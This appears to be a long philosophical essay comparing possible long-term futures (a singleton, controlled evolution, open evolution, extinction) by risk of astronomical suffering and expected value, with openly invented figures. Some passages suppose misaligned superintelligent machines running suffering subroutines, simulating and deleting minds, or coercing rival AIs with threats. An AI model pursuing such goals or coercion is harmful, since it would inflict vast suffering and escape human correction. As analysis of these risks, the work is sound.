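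Ben West argues, more hopefully, that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce cheap meat, and cheaper meat from cell cultures could close them. Machines likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. This is a good argument about inefficient suffering, but it doesn't apply where causing suffering is the cheap option or where someone wants it. Sotala and Gloor imagine online war games full of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt. If a billion players each had a thousand such characters, there would be a trillion victims.

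Undirected change may also be more likely to damage lives than improve them. Sotala and Gloor cite the "Anna Karenina principle", that success often requires many things to go right, so a single failure can spoil it. If a good life needs ten conditions and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving some upheaval, all ten survive only 35% of the time. But people are more resilient than this suggests. Slum dwellers in Calcutta report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect, though people can be satisfied with their lives and still have painful feelings.

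Some suffering might spread because people admire nature. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) worries about settlers who would fill other planets with wildlife, since most wild animals die painfully, soon after birth. Making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, and he expects digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, to arrive much sooner. But one enthusiast could launch small capsules of living things at many planets, and under open evolution nobody could prevent this. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-like planets with wildlife would, in expectation, double wild-animal suffering at any one time. People might also simulate nature, and far more planets could be turned into computers than could support life.

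### Why rivals might create suffering on purpose

If a power cares about suffering, its rivals can threaten to cause it. For example, a humane power might mind suffering wherever it occurs, while a raider doesn't mind it at all. The raider wants a star system worth 10 units to each of them. It could use 1 unit to create a billion minds in agony, and the humane power would give up 50 units to prevent this.

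The raider therefore threatens to create these minds unless it gets the star system. If the humane power believes the threat, it does better to give up the system, a loss of 10 units, than to let the raider create the minds, which it counts as a loss of 50. But once the humane power has refused, the raider would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A raider that weighed only the consequences from then on would back down, so the humane power could safely refuse.

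The raider can solve this problem by giving up its own choice. It might build a machine that creates the minds automatically if the deadline passes, or edit itself so that it always carries out its threats. It might also want a reputation for following through. Let q be the chance that the humane power gives in to a committed raider. The threat is worth making if:

10q > 1 × (1 − q)

This holds whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. A raider could expect nine refusals out of ten and still gain on average, although each refusal would leave a billion minds in agony. The fewer resources it takes to create suffering, the lower the required chance of success.

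The humane power could commit first, by making itself unable to give in. If the raider knows about this commitment, it has nothing to gain from a threat. The danger is that each side commits without knowing that the other has, or that the raider mistakes a real commitment for a bluff. The suffering then happens even though neither side benefits. Threats often work without anyone carrying them out, and a shared norm against giving in could make them rarer, so nobody knows how much suffering they would cause.

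This also complicates attempts to build safe AI. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goals fail some safety test. They warn against using "reduce suffering" as the fallback goal if several superintelligences exist, because the others could coerce the AI by creating suffering.

A singleton removes most of this risk within its own domain. Nobody else there has enough independent power to back a large threat, and the singleton can disarm anyone who tries. It could still face threats from aliens. Before it forms, rivals competing to control it might also make worse threats than usual, because the prize would be so large.

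### A singleton's power to ban suffering or spread it

A compassionate singleton could ban cruel games, painful labour and the spread of wildlife everywhere it ruled, but one that did not care could allow all of them everywhere or organise them itself.

Ruthless people may be more likely to gain supreme power, and with advanced technology a cruel ruler could keep his enemies alive indefinitely to punish them. Cruelty among the public could have the same result. Roman crowds enjoyed watching gladiators die, and many people today want criminals to suffer. Even a generous constitution could lead to suffering. If it gave each of eight billion people a planet to run without any rules, and one in a million were a sadist, sadists would run 8,000 planets.

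An indifferent machine might cause more suffering than a cruel person. Sotala and Gloor point out that human empathy evolved for reasons that may not apply to a machine that doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Such a machine might use "suffering subroutines", small programs that run inside larger ones and feel something like pain as they learn. It might also commit what Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a simulation. For instance, it could simulate people in detail to study their psychology and then delete them, or replay the evolution of life many times to estimate how common aliens are.

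Even a machine with kind aims could cause suffering. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, or about 3 × 10²¹ per year. A machine that took this figure literally and aimed to maximise happiness might launch robots that suffer, because it would judge that spending a year designing painless ones would lose too many potential lives. A machine whose goals covered only humanlike minds might ignore suffering in all other kinds.

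Goals that are almost right may be more dangerous than goals that are completely wrong. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to fill the universe with feeling beings, although Tomasik thinks it might still experiment on them or build robots that suffer. A machine with a slightly wrong version of human values would create enormous numbers of minds and might treat them badly. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. A machine that gave such values too much weight could enforce them on a vast scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving a machine a complete representation of human values, so that a small error, such as a reversed sign, couldn't make it pursue the worst outcomes by those values.

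No outside power could correct a singleton's mistake. Another advantage of a world of many powers follows from an argument by Shulman. Some groups might use matter to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others might do the same with pain. If pleasure and pain require equal energy, even a slight tendency towards kindness would leave more pleasure than pain overall. A callous singleton could forbid the kind groups from producing this pleasure.

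Tomasik is nevertheless more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, partly because minds would be under less pressure to learn as fast as possible. He doesn't think this would end suffering, since people could still simulate Darwinian life or use programs that learn from pain. A singleton therefore seems to widen the range of outcomes, since it offers the best chance of abolishing extreme suffering but could also make it universal.

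### Rules that could protect minds

Under controlled evolution, people could keep inventing new kinds of mind, so preventing suffering would depend on enforced rules. A law against causing suffering would be hard to apply because nobody knows which programs can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, inspectors could look for that. But if very simple algorithms can suffer, almost any large program might contain some suffering.

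The upload city could begin with rules that inspectors can check. It could give every worker a right to pause or shut itself down that no employer can remove. It could also require a licence to simulate detailed minds and permission to launch living things into space. Making it a crime to give in to extortion would be one way for a humane power to commit itself in advance to refusing.

Each rule would have loopholes. An employer could get around the right to stop by copying only workers who never want to use it. The city would therefore also need limits on how employers edit workers, and perhaps a tax on training that relies on pain.

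The minds most at risk can't enforce these rules themselves or offer anything in return for protection. Of the three barriers to competition that Assadi lists, a world government could enforce the rules directly, and strong coordination could do so if inspectors had access to every large computer. A strong defensive advantage would be much less useful, because although it would let a humane community keep its own laws, it would also prevent outsiders from stopping a neighbour that tortured minds.

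A treaty against torture as entertainment would probably be easier to reach than one against painful labour. Banning such entertainment would barely reduce economic output, so a power could do it without falling behind its rivals. If pain makes workers more productive, a ban on painful labour would be much harder to keep. Tomasik encourages people who fear the spread of suffering to bargain with those who want to settle space, offering to drop their opposition in return for safeguards. He cites Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated games like the one between the two traders, in which the most successful strategies were never the first to cheat.

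### Selection for happiness

Pearce expects selection itself to make people happier. On average, people never fully recover from events such as widowhood or disability, but the lift from marriage fades almost completely. One explanation for this fading is that everyone has a *hedonic set-point*, a usual level of mood to which they tend to return. Pearce argues that once parents can choose their children's genes, few will choose a disposition to depression, so set-points will rise with each generation.

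Even weak preferences could have large effects. If parents' choices raised the average set-point by a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, the average person after 30 generations would be more cheerful by nature than all but about one in 700 people today. At 25 years per generation, this would take 750 years. Pearce expects such gains to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

For this to work, whoever chooses must care how the new person will feel. Parents usually do, but a firm that orders ten thousand copies of a worker may care only about output. Cheerful people must also be able to compete, or other pressures will undo the parents' choices. Long gaps between generations would help, because families could see how earlier choices turned out. An upload that copied itself daily would have little time to learn from its mistakes.

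Pearce also assumes that people will learn to control the brain's reward circuits well enough to make unpleasant experience physically impossible. He expects accidents and personal tragedies before then. His argument mainly concerns biological people, since he sees no sign that digital computers feel anything. An economy of uploads would contain neither suffering nor happiness if computers can never feel. If they can, his mechanism may not apply to most future minds.

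### Whether survival is good in expectation

People who want to reduce the risk of extinction usually assume that the future will be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend this assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They start from the premises that the coming billions of years matter morally and that we should act on the preferences we would have after careful reflection. Our descendants will have more knowledge and time to reflect, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to want roughly what we would want on reflection, and to have the technology to bring it about. They guess that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims we would share as on aims opposed to them.

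They also offer reasons for people who care mainly about suffering to want to prevent human extinction. If humanity dies out, others might colonise space and do more harm. Humans might also relieve suffering on other planets through what Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage cooperation between countries.

Critics have attacked both the forecast and the moral assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate that humans would relieve more suffering in space than they created depends heavily on the guess of 40 to 1. A ratio of 10 to 1 reverses the result if everything else stays the same. The ratio also leaves out harm that people cause as a by-product of other aims. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would reduce the suffering humans cause would not have foreseen factory farming. In 2012, people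 slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food.

The past few centuries give reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Violence, disease and poverty have declined, and most people want good things at least for themselves. But progress has mostly helped those who could demand it, and many future minds may be as powerless as farm animals. Good futures may also be harder to produce than bad ones, because a good future may need knowledge, love and freedom as well as pleasure, while pain alone may be enough for a bad one. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, whereas a world of intense pain would be terrible.

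Survival would at least let people change course later if they learned that spreading through space was a mistake, but Tomasik doubts that they would. He expects most people who found a huge new source of computing power to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented, ignoring happiness. His main reason is that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds.

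The prospect of alien colonists doesn't necessarily change this. In Tomasik's illustration, colonisation guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by anyone else causes 1. If there is an even chance that human values lose control of colonisation from Earth, its expected harm is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

If humanity dies out, the expected harm equals the probability that somebody else colonises the same region. Human survival therefore reduces suffering only if this probability is above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. The figures are invented, and he regards the question as uncertain.

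The forecasts support caution more than pessimism, because they leave room for a good future but make it unreasonable to treat survival as enough. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that even someone who is sure survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding how much priority to give it. How good it is depends partly on ethics.

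### Ranking extinction against open evolution

*Symmetric views*, such as classical utilitarianism, treat happiness and suffering of equal size as cancelling out. *Moderate views* give suffering more weight, but only by a finite amount. *Strongly suffering-focused views* hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, or that happiness is valuable only as relief from suffering. These views would rank extinction and open evolution as follows, leaving aside how extinction comes about:

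| How open evolution turns out | Symmetric | Moderate | Strongly suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives, no suffering | Open evolution is better | Open evolution is better | Open evolution is better, or a tie |
| Many happy lives, a few in agony | Open evolution is better | Depends on the weight given to suffering | Extinction is better |
| Mostly miserable lives | Extinction is better | Extinction is better | Extinction is better |
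| Nobody feels anything | A tie | A tie | A tie |

A symmetric view that adds up everyone's welfare implies that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh the torment of a billion people, which many people find hard to accept. Suppose one world has a billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units, and another has a billion people in torment, at −100 each, and 300 billion whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The first world totals 100 billion units and the second 200 billion, so the second is better on the symmetric view. Strongly suffering-focused views can be awkward too, since some of them imply that an empty universe is better than a galaxy of splendid lives in which one person suffers horribly. Moderate views soften both results, but they need some way of choosing how much extra weight to give suffering.

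Wild animals could go on suffering on Earth for a very long time after human extinction. A collapse that left survivors could be worse if hardship made them cruel and their descendants later settled space with those values.

Ranking an empty universe above a bad future does not justify trying to cause extinction. Killing people would violate their rights, and a failed attempt could leave behind a more brutal civilisation. Tomasik recommends making space colonisation more humane if it happens. People who hope to create many future lives can support that too, since a ban on torturing simulated minds would interfere very little with their goal.

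## The expected value of the four futures compared

People who agree about every safeguard can still disagree about which future to aim at. A resident of the upload city who mainly fears extinction may be willing to give up almost anything for a singleton, while her neighbour may think the wrong singleton would waste everything survival made possible. To compare their positions, we need to estimate how likely civilisation is to survive on each path and how good its future would be if it did.

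MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives was below 0.01 in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Arguments about moral agreement and trade then raised it to nearly 0.1, and, according to Forethought, closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 0.05 and 0.1. Arguments alone raised the estimate about tenfold, without new observations, which shows how uncertain such figures are.

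Let S be the chance of survival and F the value of the future given survival. Guaranteeing survival would gain (1 − S) × F, and making every surviving future as good as possible would gain S × (1 − F). The second gain is larger by a factor of:

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The factor was 36 in the earlier example, where S was 0.8 and F was 0.1. It falls to 1.9 with S = 0.65 and F = 0.5, and rises to 9,801 with S = 0.99 and F = 0.01. A supplement to MacAskill's essays treats this whole range as reasonable and settles on a factor of about 100. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that people may be able to do little to improve the quality of the far future, however much there is to gain.

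Multiplying S by F also hides a connection between them. The supplement imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 0.19. In a badly run one, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 0.01. The average risk is 20% and the average quality is 0.1. But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% sure that she lives in the badly run world, because most catastrophes happen there. The future she has saved is then worth only:

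0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

A singleton that people create in a panic, to stop a disaster already under way, could easily have this problem.

### Why survival might be worth so little

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future can lose most of its value through a single mistake that nobody living in it notices. Suppose the upload city ends war, poverty and forced labour, and all its residents approve of how it is run. It might still use its hardware for a few extremely long lives when many shorter ones would have been better, or the reverse. It might also create minds that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. Such minds would be very valuable if only pleasure matters, but nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter more. In either case, the residents would see no reason to change anything.

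Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not think these things were wrong. People with many different moral outlooks also consider the present world deeply flawed. Environmentalists object to the loss of species, socialists to extreme inequality, and religious believers to the number of people who follow another faith or none.

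A toy model shows how such flaws could compound. It treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average value is about 6.5% of that.

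That result is close to MacAskill's estimate, but only because the model has five independent factors. With three independent factors, the average future would achieve about 15% of the value of one at the 99.9th percentile. If the five factors always rose and fell together, it would achieve about 17%. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about how it treats digital workers will probably think carefully about other things too.

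Size could matter even more. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to the resources that people put to the best use, a civilisation that perfected the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using all the galaxies for something only pleasant might not be much better, because the best uses of matter and energy may be many times better than typical ones.

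Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most ways of putting a ceiling on value don't avoid this conclusion. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over so small a range value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If it applies only to the value humanity adds, the result depends on how one combines good and bad. Suppose one totals the good and the bad separately, with a ceiling on each, and one solar system of happy people takes the good more than halfway to its ceiling. Then one solar system of misery takes the bad more than halfway to its own ceiling, so a civilisation with 10²² happy star systems and one miserable one achieves less than half of the possible value.

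Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling makes a great future much easier to reach. But it also has an odd result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some number of happy galaxies, adding one pleasant solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

These arguments are effective against anyone who wants a simple formula for the value of a future, but less so against someone who is more confident that a free and happy solar system would be a great success than she is in any formula. She should score many surviving futures much higher than MacAskill does.

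A narrow target is also easier to hit if people aim at it. Forethought considers whether most people with power might come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. In that case, even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future, and a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this. Forethought doubts that such agreement will happen. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people don't care about them once they learn them, or avoid learning them at all. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to agree. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

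Today's agreement about health, wealth and freedom may not last either, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has enough of them and has to decide what to use them for, disagreements may become much more obvious.

### A comparison with invented figures

The figures in this table are invented. They illustrate the choice of which future to aim at, so each row includes the ways the attempt could fail. Each cell gives a probability followed by a value on the scale where an empty universe is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. "Extinct" includes permanent collapse, which is treated as worth 0 for simplicity.

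| Aim | Good | Mediocre | Worse than empty | Extinct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled singleton | 0.30, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.10, −0.3 | 0.20, 0 | 0.17 |
| Controlled evolution | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.1 | 0.05, −0.2 | 0.25, 0 | 0.16 |
| Open evolution | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.15, −0.1 | 0.30, 0 | 0.035 |
| Extinction | | | | 1, 0 | 0 |

For the singleton, the calculation is:

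0.30 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × (−0.3) + 0.20 × 0 = 0.17

A good singleton has the highest value in the table because it can direct more resources to the best uses than anyone else could, and a bad one has the lowest because it is an oppressive regime that nobody can correct. Under controlled evolution, people can keep trying different ways of life, which makes a mediocre result somewhat better and an oppressive one less likely. Open evolution has a 5% chance of going well, which might happen if patient altruists end up with a large share of the resources. Its most likely result is a populous civilisation that has lost most of what people now value.

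Dividing each total by the chance of survival gives the average value of a surviving future. This is about 0.21 for both the singleton and controlled evolution, and 0.05 for open evolution. The singleton's small lead over controlled evolution therefore comes entirely from its higher chance of survival, 80% instead of 75%. If a struggle to create a singleton lowered that chance to 75%, the two would have about the same expected value.

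### Which assumptions decide the ranking

One could give futures that are worse than empty a greater weight, k. The expected values would then be 0.20 − 0.03k for the singleton, 0.17 − 0.01k for controlled evolution and 0.05 − 0.015k for open evolution.

| Weight k | Controlled singleton | Controlled evolution | Open evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.028 |
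| 4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.10 |

Controlled evolution has a higher expected value than the singleton once k exceeds 1.5. Open evolution falls below extinction when k exceeds about 3.3, and the singleton does so when k exceeds about 6.7. Controlled evolution stays above extinction until k reaches 17.

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. His weight applies to the suffering itself, while k applies to the total value of a future, so a heavier weight on suffering would also lower the value of good futures that contain some. But if k is anywhere near his range, controlled evolution clearly has the highest expected value on these figures. If the scores already reflect a heavy weight on suffering, k should stay at 1 to avoid counting that weight twice.

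The singleton's score also depends heavily on the character of whoever ends up in control. Each percentage point of probability that moves from a good singleton to an oppressive one lowers its expected value by 0.009. Moving just over one point puts the singleton behind controlled evolution. Moving 15 points reduces its expected value to 0.035, which eliminates its lead over open evolution. Probably no one could estimate the chance of a permanent tyranny even to within 15 points.

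Defenders of open evolution could dispute the 5% chance that it goes well. To match the singleton's expected value of 0.17, open evolution would need a 35% chance of a good outcome, with the extra 30 percentage points taken from the mediocre outcome. This would be plausible if patient people with good values already held a large share of the world's power, but much less so if such people were rare.

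Someone who thinks that a free and happy solar system would be nearly as good as the best possible future might score both good and mediocre futures at 0.9. The expected values then become 0.60 for the singleton, 0.62 for controlled evolution and 0.48 for open evolution. This brings open evolution closer to the other two, and most of the remaining gap comes from its greater risk of ending in extinction or misery. But she should raise the scores only if she thinks the mediocre futures would be free and happy, because a galaxy of unfeeling modules would still be worth nothing.

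The value assigned to extinction could also be wrong, because the universe may not stay empty without us. Forethought's supplement gives a rough guess of about 50% for the chance that aliens would settle our part of space if no intelligent life from Earth did. If what they built were worth 0.05 in expectation, extinction would be equal in value to open evolution, whose surviving futures are also worth 0.05 on average.

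People who are unsure which moral view is right also face the difficulty of comparing value across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a cautious option that has a 90% chance of a pleasant future on a modest scale and a 5% chance each of a nearly ideal future and extinction. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of a nearly ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among three views that differ on whether there is a limit to how good or how bad a future can be. If one gives the gap between extinction and the best future the same importance under all three views, the cautious option is clearly better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If one compares the views in pairs and looks for outcomes on which each pair plausibly agrees, the ambitious option is better. There is no accepted way to choose between these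 methods. The choice between controlled evolution and a singleton has a similar structure, though with less extreme figures, so changing the method of comparison could reverse that ranking too.

### One ruler or many

The table treats a singleton as one kind of thing, but power within a singleton could belong to one person or to billions. Suppose that 10% of people have the right values and that the future's value is the square root of the share of power they hold. If everyone shares power equally, the future is worth:

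√0.1 ≈ 0.32

If one random person rules instead, the future has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and a 90% chance of being worth 0, so its expected value is 0.10. Sharing power is more than three times as good. But if value is the square of the share, shared power gives 0.1² = 0.01, while the random ruler still gives 0.10. If value is proportional to the share, the two arrangements are equally good. If ruthless people are more likely than others to seize power, a real ruler will probably be worse than a random one.

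Moral trade is a good reason to expect something like the square root. In such a trade, people with different values make a deal that each thinks improves the world, as in Tomasik's example of the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists.

Such trades could be extremely valuable when people divide up space. Suppose that 98% of the upload city's residents want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and have no use for other galaxies. Another 1% have the right values and would use distant galaxies extremely well. The last 1% want the same galaxies for huge monuments to themselves. The majority would give up its claims for little in return, and the two small groups would each end up with about half of the distant galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, the future is worth about 0.5, even though only 1% of residents have the right values.

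Forethought points out that some goods can also satisfy two groups at once. People who care only about pleasure and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. But two groups that believe in worshipping different gods may have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar.

Trade helps much less if most people want as many galaxies as they can get, because nobody will then sell them cheaply. Forethought suggests that this may become more common as people grow richer, since someone who already has every comfort might start collecting galaxies for their own sake. This is a reason to bargain early, while most people would still be satisfied with a small share. A majority could also prevent beneficial trades by voting to ban what a minority values most, and threats that people carry out could destroy more value than trade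 creates.

Trade also requires that somebody with the right values has a share of power to trade with. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 10,000 has these values. If ten people share power, there is only a 0.1% chance that at least one of them does. With 50,000 people, the chance is over 99%. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so and nobody could stop him, the chance of having at least one person with the right values and no destroyers is:

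| People sharing power | Chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |

The best number in this example is about 46,000. The calculation assumes that the people's values are independent, which would be far from true of a dictator's friends or the staff of one company. It also assumes that a destroyer can act alone. If the city could reliably stop him, the risk of destruction would be no reason to exclude anyone.

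A singleton with widely shared power could therefore do well, since it could enforce bargains and stop destroyers while keeping many moral outlooks represented. In a singleton with one ruler, that ruler has no equal to trade with. Open evolution begins with many potential traders, but competition may eliminate those with the right values before the most important bargains happen.

### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

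A simpler approach would be to ignore most of these figures and try to avoid disaster. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok's ranking of the futures in the table depends on how we interpret the "drastic" loss of potential that an existential catastrophe involves. If only extinction counts, the singleton ranks first, with an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If futures worse than an empty universe also count, the singleton and controlled evolution tie at 70%. If a mediocre future counts as well, because it loses at least nine-tenths of the possible value, the chances fall to 30% for the singleton and 25% for controlled evolution.

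Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that Maxipok can give bad advice even when it is clear what counts as a catastrophe. In its main example, small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make the world less diverse and more authoritarian, which would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If the future without this government is worth 1 provided that humanity survives, the expected values are:

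Without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

With the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Following Maxipok means choosing the government, although it is the worse option. It is worse only because the risk lasts for a single century. If the 1% risk returned every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94%, and the government would be the better choice. The example refutes Maxipok as a strict rule, but it doesn't show that people should usually accept a little more risk of extinction for a better society.

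To separate the two kinds of benefit, let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b refers to a baseline and x to some alternative. The gain from choosing the alternative is:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the benefit of greater safety and the second is the benefit of a better future. With open evolution as the baseline, the singleton as the alternative, and extinction as the only catastrophe, the invented figures give a gain of 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.1625 = 0.005 + 0.13 = 0.135. About 96% of the singleton's advantage therefore comes from the quality of the future, and the rest comes from a better chance of survival.

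Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Forethought calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and quotes Bostrom as accepting that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in value. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might never learn what is best, or might learn it and not care.

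Another defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future either contains it or is worth very little by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed, and Forethought remains agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may too.

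Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better, the future need not be all or nothing, because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that use resources this way control 30% of the galaxies and everyone else achieves almost nothing, the future is worth about 0.3. Raising their share to 31% would improve it without preventing any catastrophe. This seems to be the best objection to Dichotomy, since it requires only that no single group decides everything. The objection is weaker for a controlled singleton, where one power decides the main course of civilisation and the outcome could be closer to all or nothing.

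Maxipok could also be a good guide if every effect except extinction faded with time. But lock-in might make some institutions and claims to territory last almost indefinitely.

### The value of deciding later

The table compares only choices made now, though a civilisation might learn something by waiting. Suppose the upload city doesn't know whether the machines that would run a singleton can be kept loyal. Aiming at a singleton is worth 0.30 if they can and 0.04 if they can't. Both are equally likely, so the average is 0.17, as in the table. Controlled evolution is worth 0.16 in either case.

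If the city has to decide today, it should choose the singleton, which is worth 0.17. If it first finds out about the machines, it can build the singleton when they are reliable and choose controlled evolution when they aren't:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.23

The extra 0.06 is the *option value* of waiting. Waiting would be worthwhile even with up to a 26% chance that the city died out in the meantime. If the danger is instead that competition gets out of control and leaves the city with open evolution, worth 0.035, waiting is better as long as the chance of this is below about 31%.

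Waiting has option value only if the city is able and willing to act on what it learns. If it would build the singleton regardless of the findings, waiting would gain nothing. The investigation would also be useless if the people who received the results no longer cared about them, as Tomasik fears in the case of space colonisation. Under open evolution, selection could change the residents' values before they decided.

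Controlled evolution therefore has an advantage not shown in the table. If its rules work, people can later replace it with a more powerful singleton, whereas a bad singleton may be impossible to remove. A singleton could also preserve options if it kept the peace and postponed every other major decision, but people would have to trust it to do so.

Forethought suggests several ways to postpone irreversible decisions without creating a singleton. International laws about digital minds and resources in space could expire unless governments renewed them. Countries could also temporarily ban claims to territory beyond Earth. Such a ban would be most useful if the first claims could become permanent.

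### Whether the expected value exists at all

All these calculations assume that each option has an expected value, even if nobody knows what it is. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that this may be false. His argument concerns people who think that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in individual lives, and that expected value is the right guide to risky choices.

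The *Pasadena game*, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how an expected value can fail to exist. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The outcome is worth 2 if this happens on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third, −4 on the fourth, and so on, with gains and losses alternating and growing. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

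The terms sum to about 0.69 in this order, but rearranging them can make the sum any number. No order is obviously the right one, so the game has no expected value.

Nobody is likely to play this game, but Wilkinson thinks the real future may resemble it. He imagines civilisation spreading as separate clusters, each of which may die out or found new ones. As the universe expands, the clusters move so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. If clusters multiply at least as fast as they die, the total amount of life could be extraordinarily large, and it could be mostly good or mostly bad. He represents the resulting probabilities with a simpler formula, in which v is the value of the future and a and b are positive constants:

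p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

For very large gains, the chance of a gain of at least a given size falls only about tenfold when that size increases 100-fold. Larger gains therefore add more to the expected value than smaller ones, and their total contribution grows without limit. The same is true of losses, so the expected value is one infinity minus another, which is undefined.

If this model has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, even for someone who doesn't believe the model. Expected value theory then can't rank a singleton above open evolution, or even rank saving a child's life above doing nothing.

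The invented table avoids the problem because it lists only a few outcomes, none worth more than 0.6. On the scale used here, 1 is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile, so rarer futures could be worth much more. The matter and energy within reach are probably finite, which would limit how much good or bad they can produce. But Wilkinson's argument requires only a small chance that there is no such limit, for instance because people might one day be able to create new universes.

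A ceiling and a floor on value would solve the problem, but would produce the strange results that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. Another solution is to become sensitive to risk, so that each further increase in an already enormous gain or loss counts for less. Wilkinson would rather keep risk neutrality if possible. His method, *Invariant Value Theory*, removes an equal small amount of probability from the best and worst ends of the range and calculates the expected value of what remains. The final value is the number this result approaches as the amount removed shrinks towards zero. If the chances of good and bad futures are perfectly symmetrical, that number is 0. An extended version compares two options directly, and it can rank the options in all the kinds of choice in his examples where ordinary expected value fails.

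The extended method has its own drawbacks. It violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option. It also implies that when the model's future leans towards good outcomes, any increase in that future's probability, however small, is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today. Ordinary expected value theory already lets a small chance of a vast future outweigh large benefits in the present, but the extended method removes any limit on this. Wilkinson also accepts that his method, too, might fail for more complicated models of the future, which would again give a strong argument for becoming sensitive to risk.
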